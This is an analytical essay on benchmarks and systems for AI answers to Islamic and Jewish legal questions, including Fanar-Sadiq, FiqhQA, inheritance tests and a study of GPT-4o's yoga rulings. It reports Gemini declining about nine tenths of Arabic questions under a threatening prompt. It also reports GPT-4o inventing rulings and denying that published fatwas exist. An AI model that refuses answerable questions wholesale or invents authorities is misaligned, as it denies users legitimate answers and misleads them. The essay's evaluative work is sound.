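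FatwaQA is the closest of the five to a mufti's daily work. Its 2,000 Arabic questions cover subjects such as alms, interest, endowments, leasing and Islamic insurance, and each has a reference answer. GPT-4.1 compared every system's answer with the reference and marked it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Fanar-Sadiq scored about 20 points higher than Fanar on its own, while GPT-4.1 and ALLaM scored only 32.3% and 31.5%.

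None of the models compared with Fanar-Sadiq could search or use tools, so Gemini 3 Pro beat it on FatwaQA without looking anything up, and might do even better with access to the same collection. Fanar-Sadiq as a whole improves on Fanar, but the results can't separate the benefit of sorting questions into types from the benefit of having documents to read.

FatwaQA also can't show whether Fanar-Sadiq extends a legal method. Every question has a reference answer, and the team reports no attempt to remove the matching fatwas from the collection that the system searches. If they are in it, a high score mostly means that the search works. Deleting them and rerunning the test would be more revealing, because the system would have only related rulings to work from, as a mufti does with a new case.

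### A question with no ruling

Suppose a company sells a headset that makes people drunk by stimulating the brain. The wearer swallows nothing and sobers up when they take it off. No jurist has ruled on it, and someone asks Fanar-Sadiq whether Muslims may use it. Nobody has published such a test, so what follows is inferred from the system's design.

The classifier should sort the question correctly. Its instructions include "Is X halal?" as an example, so a question about the headset would get the same label as one about music and go to the same module.

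The search is more likely to cause trouble, because its results depend on wording. A user who writes that the headset "makes me feel drunk" will probably get fatwas on wine and narcotics. A user who calls it a brain-stimulation device for relaxing may get fatwas on medical treatment, which are likely to be permissive. A jurist would have to decide whether the ban on wine rests on intoxication alone or also requires that a person consume something. The similarity score reflects only how closely a text's topic matches the question, and a ruling on the same topic may rest on a feature that the new case lacks.

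In a collection of tens or hundreds of thousands of religious texts, a search for a clearly worded legal question will probably find at least one text with a similarity above 0.3. The model will then have documents to write from, whether or not they fit the question.

The model may well restate the ruling in the medical fatwas and permit the headset if it is given those. If it is given the fatwas on wine and narcotics, it could instead forbid the headset by analogy, because the headset also intoxicates. This would be method extension, which the instructions allow by listing analogy as a source. But as Abbas and colleagues summarise them, the instructions don't include a method for finding the reason for a ruling or checking that a new case shares it.

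The citation step wouldn't catch the mistaken permission, because the tag would lead to a real fatwa. A user who checked only that the source exists would be reassured. A made-up reference is easier to detect because the user can't find the source.

The paper has little on what happens when the search finds nothing suitable. It mentions error messages in Arabic and English for timeouts, failed searches, broken tools and malformed questions. These seem to be technical faults, which would not include a search that returns 12 unsuitable fatwas. The instruction to admit uncertainty applies when sources conflict, but the fatwas on medical treatment might all agree. Other modules have clearer rules. In the supplication tool, the model must reply "none" if no stored occasion fits the request, and the prayer-time tool defaults to Doha, with a warning, when it can't identify the user's city.

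Abbas and colleagues write that such a system should handle abstention explicitly and refer people to qualified scholars on high-stakes or personal matters. But they report only the share of correct answers, although the judge could also label questions as not attempted. It is therefore unknown how often Fanar-Sadiq declines to answer, or whether it declines when it should.

### Saudi Arabia's fatwa robot

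The Saudi authority in charge of religious affairs at the Grand Mosque in Mecca handles unfamiliar questions more simply, by referring them to a cleric. During Ramadan 2025 it introduced Manara, a robot that answers pilgrims' questions about religious law. According to Gulf News' *Ramadan 2025* (2025), the authority's president, Abdulrahman Al-Sudais, said that the robot answers from an "integrated, governed database" and offers a video call with a cleric if the question is not already stored. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that the database contains previously verified fatwas for frequently asked questions and that the robot supports at least 11 languages. Saudi Gazette's *New AI-powered robot enhances pilgrim experience at Grand Mosque in Makkah* (2025) reports that the authority launched a second version that May, which also connects pilgrims to muftis by video when it cannot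 answer.

If these descriptions are accurate, Manara retrieves precedents and leaves everything else to people. It doesn't need a theory of analogy, because a scholar on the video link provides one. The most important step is deciding whether a pilgrim's question is the same as a stored one, and the press reports don't explain how the software does this. Loose matching could give the headset's owner the ruling on medical devices. Strict matching would avoid that, but would also send scholars many questions that match stored ones in everything but wording. The reports also don't give the share of questions that reach a scholar or any measure of accuracy.

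Al Jazeera's *"محراب رقمي" .. التكنولوجيا تتحول إلى "رفيق إيماني" داخل الحرمين* also describes a newer telephone system that pilgrims can use instead of a robot to reach a mufti. It automatically connects a caller to the nearest available mufti on his own phone. Pilgrims can call, for example, when they become unsure during a rite whether they have performed it validly. The software selects the mufti, who answers the question without its help.

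### Rebbe.io and the hallway lights

Rebbe.io, an experimental assistant for Jewish law, works without such a handover. Danielle Sobkin, who works in finance and technology, describes using it in an opinion piece for J. Weekly. A friend had asked a group chat whether she could walk through her hallway on Shabbat now that the lights had motion sensors, and someone posted Rebbe.io's ruling. Sobkin then put a similar question to it herself, adding that the hallway was her only exit. In nine seconds she had 327 words and four suggested routes to permission:

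1. The person causes the light only indirectly (*grama*).
2. The person doesn't intend to turn it on (*davar she'eino mitkaven*).
3. The person does the act in an unusual way (*shinui*), such as pressing a button with a knuckle.
4. The person should consult a local Orthodox rabbi.

All three legal categories are real, and a rabbi might well consider them, but they are harder to apply to the hallway. In Sobkin's summary, the answer's example of indirect action is setting off a sensor unintentionally, which mixes the first two categories. Pressing a button with a knuckle doesn't help someone who has no button to press. Lack of intention seems more relevant, but Jewish law generally withdraws that leniency when the result is inevitable, and walking through the only exit is almost certain to set off a working sensor above it. Sobkin's summary doesn't show whether the full answer dealt with this.

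The answer therefore reads like a list of the headings under which rabbis discuss Sabbath appliances, and does little to work out which of them applies. That would be consistent with precedent retrieval, but the evidence is a critic's short summary of one answer. The question was probably not novel, since rabbis have argued for decades about the indirect and unintended effects of electrical devices. Sobkin writes that Rebbe.io draws on digitised Jewish texts and compares it to a ChatGPT trained on the Jewish canon, so it is unclear whether it searches those texts, learned from them in training, or both.

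Her friend never asked a rabbi, because the AI answer "was good enough". Recommending a rabbi after listing three reasons to permit something is no substitute for abstention, because the model has already answered the question.

Other Jewish assistants differ in what they are designed to answer. Bar-Ilan University's library guide *Artificial Intelligence* lists Rebbe.io alongside Rav Dicta, a "virtual rabbi" that searches and analyses rabbinic literature to answer halakhic questions. By contrast, *Learn about the technology and guardrails of our library chatbot*, from the online library Sefaria, explains that Sefaria's assistant has safeguards against issuing rulings or producing its own interpretations. These safeguards apply to old and new questions alike, so the software doesn't need to distinguish between them.

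### FiqhQA and the effect of a warning

Two studies measured how often models answer religious questions correctly and what happens when they are allowed to decline. For *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025), Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues wrote 120 questions from the *Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia*, a standard reference on the positions of the four Sunni schools. They asked each question in Arabic and English for each school, which makes 960 items. One question is whether Muslims may hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. Hanafis and Malikis say no, because they regard the Prophet's prayer for the absent king of Abyssinia as his personal privilege. Shafi'is and Hanbalis say yes, because they hold that such a privilege would have to be proven.

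The team used GPT-4o to turn the encyclopedia's rulings into questions and answers, which people then checked. GPT-4o also graded the models, including itself. The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers for the three best of the six models. The Fanar model tested was an earlier version with 9 billion parameters.

| Model | Language | Maliki | Hanafi | Shafi'i | Hanbali | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
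| GPT-4o | English | 37 | 56 | 41 | 49 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | Arabic | 26 | 30 | 29 | 28 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 34 | 50 | 36 | 42 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Arabic | 17 | 31 | 28 | 26 | 26 |
| Fanar | English | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 | 37 |
| Fanar | Arabic | 23 | 31 | 28 | 29 | 28 |

The other three models, ALLaM among them, averaged 24% or less in English and 9% or less in Arabic.

All the models did worse in Arabic, although the source is in Arabic. Most of GPT-4o's drop came from answers that were partly rather than fully correct, and its share of entirely wrong answers rose only from 17% to 19%. The grading could mark an answer down for including relevant but unrequested material, so longer answers may explain some of the gap.

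In English, GPT-4o does better on Hanafi questions than on those about other schools. Atif and colleagues suggest that the model relies on the school with the most text online, which would explain the result. The Hanafi reference answers may also be more accurate, because the researchers knew that school best and corrected several of its entries. Fanar shows no Hanafi advantage in English, which is some evidence against this second explanation, since every model was scored against the same reference answers.

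To test abstention, the team added a warning to a tenth of the questions, 48 in each language. The model had to reply "I don't know" at the slightest doubt, "or you will go to jail". A stricter version added that the user would be imprisoned and fined for the model's mistakes.

Under the basic warning in Arabic, Gemini declined about 90% of the questions and got about 1% wrong. In English, Gemini declined 20% and got 40% wrong, GPT-4o declined none and got about 45% wrong, and Fanar declined 25% and got 48% wrong. Under the strict warning in Arabic, Gemini again declined 90%, Fanar declined 84%, and GPT-4o declined 38% and got 30% wrong. In English, the strict warning made GPT-4o and Gemini decline more often, but Fanar declined only 4% and got 54% wrong.

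Atif and colleagues praise Gemini and Fanar for their caution, but that caution seems poorly targeted. Without a warning, 77% of Gemini's Arabic answers were at least partly correct, so when it declined nine questions in ten, it almost certainly withheld many usable answers. Fanar declined about 12 of the 48 English questions under the mild warning but only about 2 under the severe one, which was meant to make it more cautious. On this evidence, whether a model declined depended more on the language of the question and the wording of the prompt than on its knowledge of the law. The samples are small, with each question counting for about two percentage points, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

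Every answer in FiqhQA came from the encyclopedia, so it contains no questions without an established answer. Atif and colleagues call completely new questions a greater challenge and suspect that ijtihad may need more than current language models can do, but their experiment doesn't test this. They also point out that declining to answer is not enough in commercial and social matters, because a competent adviser notices what the question leaves out and asks for it.

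### Searching the Quran in steps

In the second study, *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*, Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues (2026) examine what better searching can do. They built ISLAMICFAITHQA, the set of 3,810 short questions on which Fanar-Sadiq scored 65.4%. To make it, they took difficult items from existing tests and had GPT-4.1 rewrite them so that each has one brief answer. Inheritance makes up 26.4% of the set and general jurisprudence 17.4%.

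The team compared two methods of searching the Quran's 6,236 verses. In the standard method, a program finds the five verses most similar to the question and gives them to the model, which then answers. In the stepwise method, which the team calls *agentic*, the model chooses its own searches. It can look for verses on a topic, read a particular verse, search within a chapter, and try again before answering. With this method, the small general model Qwen3-4B made about six searches or lookups per question and took 3.45 seconds, compared with 0.52 seconds for the standard method.

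One question asks when the time for the dawn prayer begins. With the standard search, Qwen3-4B answered sunrise, which is when the time ends. With the stepwise search, it cited Quran 2:187 and correctly answered "true dawn", when the first light becomes distinct from the night.

Qwen3-4B's score rose from 21.9% to 30.8% after further training on Islamic material, then to 38.9% with the standard search and 48.9% with the stepwise search. Fanar-2-27B, which got no extra training, rose from 48.7% to 51.5% with the standard search and 57.3% with the stepwise search. An automated judge graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 79% of a sample of 200, so small differences are unreliable, but a gain of 10 points on this many questions, like Qwen3-4B's from the stepwise search over the standard one, is probably real.

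Fanar-Sadiq scores higher still, at 65.4%, perhaps because it can search law books and fatwas as well as the Quran. The scores are not quite comparable, because the Fanar-Sadiq paper lists the test as bilingual, but its scores for Fanar and ALLaM are identical to the Arabic-only scores that Bhatia and colleagues published.

Bhatia and colleagues also looked at 36 questions that Qwen3-4B failed with the standard search but answered correctly with the stepwise one. It had first answered 12 of them wrongly and declined the other 24, so most of the recoveries came from questions on which it had given up too early. Persistence is a clear improvement when an answer exists, as it does for every question in ISLAMICFAITHQA. On a novel question it might be harmful, because a model that keeps searching until it finds something usable has more chances to settle on a ruling that doesn't apply. The study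 can't measure how often this would happen. The team also left out questions on which the schools legitimately differ.

### Having no source and facing a new question

When a model declines to answer because it found no source, the question isn't necessarily new. Jurists may have decided it in a ruling that is missing from the model's collection or memory. A model may also find a source that seems to apply to a question jurists haven't decided.

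A database of fatwas may have no entry on stealing an electric car. A program that answers only stored questions would decline or call a scholar, although the question isn't new. The opposite error could occur with a collection of responsa that ends before the LED. A search for a question about LEDs would find many similarly worded rulings on electric light. A program that declines only when its search finds nothing would then answer confidently from rulings on glowing filaments, even though the reason behind those rulings doesn't apply to LEDs.

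Raising the similarity threshold wouldn't solve this. The program would decline more often on the car, but the rulings on filament bulbs would still be among the best matches for the LED. To notice that the LED is different, a program has to work out why the old ruling applied and check whether the new case shares that reason, which is a large part of drawing an analogy. A system can answer "I don't know" to nine questions in ten without doing any of this, but one that could reliably flag new questions would have some of the ability needed to answer them.

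Someone whose question is merely missing from the collection needs a better library or a referral, while someone with a new question could use an explanation of which rulings come close, where each stops applying, and what a jurist would have to decide. A scholar on Manara's video link can give either reply, so the robot doesn't have to determine which one the pilgrim needs.

An experiment could separate the two by mixing three kinds of question: ordinary ones, old ones whose rulings the testers had deleted from the collection, and ones that jurists first decided after the collection was closed. The system would have to identify which kind each question was as well as answer it. FiqhQA and ISLAMICFAITHQA supply only the ordinary questions.

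## Inheritance law and new combinations of heirs

In most areas of fiqh, it is hard to test a model on questions it has never seen answered, because someone must first establish that no jurist has answered them. Inheritance partly avoids this problem because Islamic law gives many relatives a fixed fraction of the estate, so a tester can invent a family that appears in no fatwa and still know the right answer. The law recognises more than 20 kinds of relative, and even 20, each either present or absent, make more than a million combinations.

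Existing rules determine how to divide an estate among a new combination of heirs, so the question is not legally new. The model still has to apply those rules, unless it was trained on a case similar enough to have the same answer.

### The pulpit case

A jurist divides an estate in four steps:

1. List the relatives and remove any whom a closer relative blocks (*hajb*). A son, for example, blocks the dead person's brothers.
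2. Give the fixed shares. These depend on who else survives, so a wife gets 1/4 if her husband had no children and 1/8 if he did.
3. Give whatever is left to the residuary heirs, such as sons and brothers.
4. Adjust the shares if they add up to more than the estate, or if they leave a surplus and there is no residuary heir to take it.

Suppose a man leaves a wife, two daughters, a father and a mother. None of them blocks another from inheriting. The wife gets 1/8, the daughters share 2/3, and each parent gets 1/6. In twenty-fourths, that is 3 + 16 + 4 + 4 = 27, so the shares add up to 27/24 of the estate.

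When the heirs' fixed shares add up to more than the estate, Sunni jurists reduce them all proportionally (*'awl*). If a wife is due 3/24, the daughters 16/24, and the father and mother 4/24 each, they receive 3, 16, 4 and 4 parts of an estate divided into 27 instead of 24. Twelver Shi'i jurists reject this method and give the wife and parents their full shares, leaving the daughters the remaining 13/24.

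| Heir | Fixed share | Sunni result | Twelver result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wife | 3/24 | 3/27 (11.1%) | 3/24 (12.5%) |
| Two daughters | 16/24 | 16/27 (59.3%) | 13/24 (54.2%) |
| Father | 4/24 | 4/27 (14.8%) | 4/24 (16.7%) |
| Mother | 4/24 | 4/27 (14.8%) | 4/24 (16.7%) |
| Total | 27/24 | 27/27 | 24/24 |

Jurists call this the pulpit case (*al-Minbariyya*), after a story retold in *Artificial Intelligence Use in the Issuance of Inheritance Fatwas* (Abdulrahman and Walusimbi, 2024). A man interrupted a sermon by Ali, the Prophet's cousin and the fourth caliph, to ask about the wife's share, and Ali replied that her eighth had become a ninth.

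Proportional reduction began as an answer to an unforeseen case. In the usual account, a woman died during the reign of Umar, the second caliph, and left a husband and two sisters. Their shares of 1/2 and 2/3 add up to 7/6, and the Quran gives no rule for the excess. Umar consulted other companions of the Prophet and reduced every share. In one version, a companion compared the heirs to creditors, who share the loss in proportion when a debtor dies owing more than he owned.

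Ibn Abbas, a younger companion, later objected, arguing that the daughters should bear the shortfall, and Twelver jurists argue similarly. On this view, the Quran sets a minimum for spouses and parents, since a wife's share drops from a quarter to an eighth but no further. Daughters have no such minimum, because they lose their fixed share and take part of the remainder whenever they have a brother.

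Both sides were extending the law's method to a question the text had left open. To answer 3/27 today, a model only has to apply the Sunni ruling and do the arithmetic.

### GPT-3.5 and the classical cases

Early models could not reliably do even that. Abdulrahman and Walusimbi put ten inheritance questions to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. One was the pulpit case, with an estate of 600,000 Kenyan shillings. GPT-3.5 gave all the fixed shares correctly, then assigned 75,000 to the wife, 400,000 to the daughters and 100,000 to each parent. These amounts total 675,000, but there was no indication in the answer that the estate was too small.

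Abdulrahman and Walusimbi write that only the wife's share was wrong, but by their own figures everyone's share should have fallen, with the daughters getting about 355,552 and each parent 88,888. Under Twelver law, only the daughters' share would be wrong. The paper's table also pairs this answer with a question about another family, evidently by mistake.

GPT-3.5 made similar errors in other cases. When a man left only a father and a grandfather, it gave the father 1/6 and the grandfather the rest, although a father blocks a grandfather and inherits everything. When the heirs were a mother and a daughter, it gave the daughter the whole surplus left after the fixed shares. Under *redistribution* (*radd*), the correct rule, the surplus is divided in proportion to those shares, so the mother and daughter split it 1 to 3.

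Two of the other named cases are exceptions to the ordinary rules. Under a ruling by Umar, if a man leaves a wife, mother and father, the mother gets a third of what remains after the wife's share. From an estate of 120,000 shillings, the wife and mother should get 30,000 each and the father 60,000. GPT-3.5 distributed only 55,000 and suggested using the rest for debts or charity. The *Akdariyya* involves a husband, mother, grandfather and full sister. Zayd ibn Thabit, another companion, solved it by pooling the grandfather's and sister's shares and dividing the pool two to one. GPT-3.5 gave the grandfather nothing.

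The model failed on standard examples from inheritance law, where it could have repeated a precedent. The results cover only ten questions and one old model, so they are a baseline at most.

### Seven models and 1,000 questions

A much larger test came from QIAS 2025, a competition in which research teams built systems to answer questions on inheritance and general Islamic knowledge. The inheritance part had 9,446 multiple-choice questions for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for the final test, according to *CVPD at QIAS 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a paper by one of the teams.

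In *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning*, Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues (2025) gave the validation questions to seven models with no special training. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions from fatwas on the website IslamWeb, and four experts in Islamic studies reviewed them. Half are beginner questions about who inherits and what the basic shares are. The advanced half have more heirs, more generations and harder fractions. Each question has six options, so guessing would score about 17%.

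| Model | Beginner (%) | Advanced (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 93.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 91.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | 86.8 | 61.2 | 74.0 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 57.8 | 39.8 | 48.8 |
| Fanar | 60.4 | 35.8 | 48.1 |
| Mistral Saba 24B | 58.6 | 30.4 | 44.5 |
| ALLaM 7B | 58.0 | 27.8 | 42.9 |

The drop from beginner to advanced questions is more informative than the overall score, because a model that relies on similar published cases should do worse as families get larger and fewer cases match. GPT-4.5 and the weaker models lost between 18 and 30 points on the advanced questions. The top two, o3 and Gemini 2.5, lost only two points each, which suggests that they were calculating the answers. Both are *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through intermediate steps before answering.

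The answers may also have been in the stronger models' training data, since IslamWeb is public. Bouchekif and colleagues presume that its fatwas were in the weaker models' training data too. If so, the weaker models failed the test despite having been trained on the fatwas.

Experts examined 142 questions that every model scoring below 50% had missed. The table shows how they classified the errors of three of those models.

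| Main error | ALLaM (%) | Fanar (%) | LLaMA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying a legal rule wrongly | 38.0 | 47.9 | 44.4 |
| Misreading the question | 4.2 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| Simple arithmetic | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Adjusting the shares or the denominator | 54.2 | 43.7 | 50.7 |

About half the errors came before any difficult calculation. Fanar's answer, for instance, gave a mother nothing instead of a sixth because it wrongly treated a son as excluding all other heirs. ALLaM's answer correctly assigned a wife an eighth of 24,000 but calculated it as 6,000 instead of 3,000.

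The smaller models consistently failed at proportional reduction, even when the question specified that it applied. One question asked for the new denominator when a woman leaves a husband, a father, a mother and a daughter. Their shares are 3, 2, 2 and 6 twelfths, which add up to 13 twelfths, so the new denominator is 13, but ALLaM answered 12. Gemini handled proportional reduction correctly throughout. It got 13 of the 142 questions wrong, though the paper's breakdown of Gemini's errors adds up to about 21.

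Gemini made legal mistakes as well as arithmetic ones. When asked for the Maliki position on an heir of indeterminate sex, it justified its answer with Shafi'i reasoning. Where jurists disagree, all the models defaulted to the majority view and left out valid minority opinions.

### Correct answers with the wrong reason

Bouchekif and colleagues also read the explanations behind 40 correct answers. They found errors of comprehension or law in 27.5% of ALLaM's explanations, 32.5% of Fanar's and 47% of LLaMA's. Gemini's were consistently sound.

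In one example, a man leaves a mother, a wife and several siblings. Fanar correctly gave the mother 1/6 but attributed this to the man's children, though he had none. A mother's share falls from 1/3 to 1/6 when the deceased has children or several siblings, and here the siblings were the reason. If a tester removed the siblings, her share should rise to 1/3, but a model whose answer really depended on the nonexistent children would still give 1/6. Inheritance law suits this kind of test well because the tester can add or remove one relative and know exactly which shares should change.

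Multiple-choice questions can hide such gaps completely. *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases* (2025), another competition paper, includes a sample question about a man who leaves a father, a wife, three daughters and a maternal grandmother, along with 25 brothers, sisters, nephews, uncles and cousins. The task is to say how many parts of the estate the wife gets.

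The father blocks all 25 of the others. The grandmother takes the sixth that a mother would have taken, which gives the same shares as the pulpit case (3, 16, 4 and 4). Because 16 parts do not divide evenly among three daughters, the jurist multiplies every share by three. The estate then has 81 parts, of which the wife gets 9.

A model that had not learned proportional reduction would also answer 9. It would start from 24 parts, multiply by three to get 72, and give the wife 9 of those, which is an eighth of the estate. A model that applies the reduction gives her a ninth, but the question cannot distinguish the two because it asks for the number of parts rather than the fraction.

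### Jais 2's inheritance score

The Jais Team ran its models on the competition's final test of 1,000 inheritance questions. According to *Jais 2*, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 39.1% and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 27.8%. ALLaM scored 36.2% and Fanar's 9-billion-parameter model 35.9%. Alibaba's general model Qwen2.5-72B scored highest among the open models, at 54.6%.

On the team's own fiqh benchmark, the larger Jais 2 scored 89.1%, the highest of any model tested, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 83.3%. Yet Jais 2 was 15 points worse than Qwen at dividing estates. It seems to have learned rulings from the religious books and fatwas in its training data without learning to combine them, much as with the dietary questions in the cooking test.

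Newer general models have not had this difficulty. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored above 90% on the QIAS questions in the Qatari team's comparison with Fanar-Sadiq. Earlier, o3 and Gemini 2.5 had also scored above 90% on the validation set.

### Solving the whole case

In *MAWARITH*, largely the same researchers (Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues, 2026) replaced multiple choice with complete solutions. They produced 12,500 cases by entering combinations of relatives into an online inheritance calculator, which supplied the correct shares. Two experts in Islamic studies then added explanations. The cases cover 36 kinds of relative, with up to 12 kinds in one family. Since the families come from a program rather than from fatwas, most have probably never appeared in print with an answer.

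The models had to list the heirs and the blocked relatives, assign the shares, determine whether an adjustment was needed, and give the final division. The score runs from 0 to 1. Identifying the heirs, assigning the initial shares and dividing the estate count for 30% each, and choosing the right adjustment counts for 10%. The table gives results on the 500 test cases.

| Model | Identifying heirs | Overall score |
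|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.945 | 0.901 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.690 | 0.437 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.693 | 0.391 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.648 | 0.390 |
| Fanar-Sadiq | 0.621 | 0.368 |
| Fanar-C-2-27B | 0.584 | 0.328 |

Fanar-Sadiq did poorly despite having its own inheritance calculator. The test's long prompt, which requires a full solution in a set format, may not have triggered the calculator.

Gemini's average score overstates its reliability. It identified all the heirs correctly in only 390 of the 500 families, so more than a fifth of its solutions went wrong at the first step. Once it had the right heirs, it almost always gave them the right shares, averaging 0.977 on that step.

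The scoring is also lenient, accepting any share within 0.1 of the correct value, where the whole estate is 1. In the pulpit case, skipping proportional reduction gives the wife 0.125 instead of 0.111 and the daughters 0.667 instead of 0.593, and both answers pass. If the final division uses the same scale, a model that ignored the excess would score 0.9. The open models' scores look worse given this leniency, since they stayed below 0.45.

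When models misidentified heirs, they usually included relatives who should get nothing. Llama sometimes gave shares to brothers and uncles even though the deceased had a son. Some errors were linguistic, such as reading the Arabic for "four daughters of a son's son" as two different kinds of heir. The researchers also gave the models the heirs as a separate list to distinguish these errors from errors of law.

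Other errors came from rules that interact. In one case, a man leaves both parents and four half-sisters on his mother's side. The father blocks the half-sisters, so they inherit nothing, but their existence still cuts the mother's share from 1/3 to 1/6. Some models identified the heirs correctly but still gave the mother 1/3. They quoted the first half of the relevant verse (Quran 4:11) and missed the exception that follows it.

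*MAWARITH* offers two explanations. The weaker models may find the most similar case in their training data, such as a fatwa, and reuse its outcome, or they may apply individual rules without checking that the results fit together. The experiment does not test the first explanation, precedent retrieval, because it does not compare families that resemble published cases with families that do not. The mistake about the mother's third seems to fit the second explanation better, since the model applied a real rule but overlooked its exception.

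### A winning system that looks up solved cases

QIAS 2026 used the same kind of task. In *CVPD at QIAS 2026*, Swaileh, Zighem and colleagues (2026) describe the winning system, which scored 0.935. They wrote a program that applies the inheritance rules and used it to generate about 100,000 different families with full solutions. For each test question, a search finds the most similar solved families and gives them to Qwen3.5-9B, a small general model, which writes the solution. Another program then checks the format and whether the final shares add up to roughly 100%.

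The small model on its own had scored 0.347 on the 200 development questions, with 19 answers missing. The two scores come from different question sets, but the gap is large enough that the solved cases and the checks almost certainly account for most of it.

The winning system therefore retrieved precedents from an unusually large library. A search through 100,000 worked families will often find one that differs from the question only in the number of daughters or the presence of a distant cousin, so a high score on new combinations of heirs does not prove that a system reasons from the rules. The tester also needs to know how close the nearest solved case was. The tester could find out how much the model can do by itself by removing the closest matches from the library in stages and measuring how quickly the score falls.

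Swaileh and colleagues attribute 42% of the remaining errors to blocking across several generations, 31% to fractions, 18% to proportional reduction and 9% to formatting. In a multi-generation family, one extra relative can change who inherits, so a similar case is least reliable as a guide for these families.

The runner-up scored 0.931. Judging by its paper's title, that system uses a language model to extract the heirs from the text and a separate component to handle the logic. If so, looking up solved cases and running a calculator work about equally well.

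### Calculating shares and choosing the rule

Gemini had no such library in the *MAWARITH* test, so its results are better evidence that a general model can apply legal rules to a combination of heirs it has not seen. Applying rules this way goes beyond restating the nearest ruling, but it does not extend a legal method. Jurists had already settled every rule the model needed, and an ordinary calculator produced the answer key.

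The pulpit case is quick to calculate, but deciding whether all the heirs or only the daughters should bear the shortfall required legal argument, and two traditions reached different conclusions. None of these tests requires a model to make that kind of decision. The *MAWARITH* cases all follow the majority opinion, so they also don't test whether a model can switch from one tradition's rule to another's.

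It would be easy to test whether a model can switch between Sunni and Twelver law. Suppose a woman leaves a husband, two daughters, a father and a mother. Their prescribed shares are 3/12, 8/12, 2/12 and 2/12, which add up to 15/12. The daughters should get 8/15 under Sunni law and 5/12 under Twelver law, and the model should explain why the Twelver division protects the shares of the husband and parents. A model could still pass just by knowing both rules.

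A harder test would use an invented inheritance code in which the heirs' shares can add up to more than the estate. The code would have no rule for the excess, but its other provisions would imply that some heirs deserve more protection than others. A model that reduced every share proportionally without considering those provisions would be repeating the Sunni solution, while arguing from them would be closer to what Umar and Ibn Abbas did.

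In actual estates, the hardest question may be who counts as an heir. If a widow gives birth from an embryo frozen before her husband died, a mufti has to decide whether the child inherits from him. If the couple had no other children, an inheritance calculator will give the widow an eighth if the mufti says yes and a quarter if he says no.

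## Chatbots compared with muftis on modern questions

Classical jurists never faced many modern problems, such as frozen embryos. Muftis have since ruled on organ transplants, insurance, bank interest and much else, and researchers in several countries have compared such rulings with a chatbot's answers. A chatbot may simply summarise a published fatwa, so interpreting the comparison requires knowing whether the fatwas were already online when the researchers asked.

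### Fourteen rulings on yoga

Jan (2026), in *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning*, tested GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, on whether Muslims may practise yoga. He collected fourteen rulings from scholars and institutions around the world. In June 2025, he asked ChatGPT one plain question about each, with no follow-ups, such as "What's MUI's fatwa on yoga?" (MUI is the Indonesian Ulema Council).

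Jan marked an answer as accurate if its conclusion matched the fatwa, even if the support for it was weak. He marked an answer as inaccurate if it contradicted the fatwa, invented a ruling, denied that a published fatwa existed, or reversed the ruling by attributing it to the wrong person. He also set out to compare sources, legal reasoning and tone, but he scored only the conclusions. He marked six of GPT-4o's answers as accurate and eight as inaccurate.

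| Scholar or institution | Ruling, as Jan summarises it | GPT-4o's answer | Jan's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dar al-Ifta, Egypt | Exercise allowed, but not under the name "yoga" | Allowed if purely physical | Wrong |
| Assim al-Hakeem | Forbidden | Allowed | Wrong |
| Assembly of Muslim Jurists of America | Allowed as exercise | Allowed as exercise | Right |
| Muhammad Salih al-Munajjid | Forbidden | No ruling; would allow secular yoga | Wrong |
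| Darul Iftaa Mahmudiyyah, Zambia | Forbidden | Allowed for medical conditions | Wrong |
| Muslim Judicial Council, South Africa | Forbidden | Forbidden | Right |
| Zakir Naik | Forbidden | Forbidden | Right |
| Jamia Binoria Aalamia, Pakistan | Avoid completely | No ruling; would allow it | Wrong |
| MUIS, Singapore | Allowed as exercise | Allowed as exercise | Right |
| Jamiatul Ulama, South Africa | Forbidden | No ruling; would allow it | Wrong |
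| MUI, Indonesia | Allowed only as pure exercise | Allowed only as pure exercise | Right |
| National Fatwa Council, Malaysia | Forbidden if it includes Hindu religious elements | Secular yoga allowed | Wrong |
| Darul Ifta Birmingham, UK | Allowed as exercise | Allowed as exercise | Right |
| IslamWeb, Qatar | Traditional yoga forbidden; a modified form may be allowed but is not recommended | Modified yoga allowed | Wrong |

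Some of the wrong answers had poor sources. For the Egyptian ruling, ChatGPT cited a news article, a Reddit thread and Wikipedia instead of the fatwa. For Assim al-Hakeem, it linked to the video in which he forbids yoga but gave the opposite conclusion and quoted a different scholar with a similar name.

For the Zambian institution, ChatGPT found a fatwa on fire cupping as a fertility treatment and concluded that yoga is allowed for medical conditions. A chatbot could make the same mistake about the drunkenness headset, by using a ruling on medical treatment to answer a different question.

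In three cases ChatGPT wrongly answered that no fatwa existed and then guessed what the scholar or institution would hold. For the Jamiatul Ulama, it argued by analogy from the Malaysian and Indonesian rulings. It only assumed that a council in South Africa would agree with councils in Southeast Asia about the same case, which is not what jurists mean by analogy. These answers show that when GPT-4o lacked a ruling, it used one from elsewhere instead of abstaining.

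### Leniency or a default answer

Jan stresses that all eight errors were on the permissive side. He concludes that ChatGPT softens strict rulings, and calls this "algorithmic taʾwīl", after the scholarly term for reading a text against its plain meaning.

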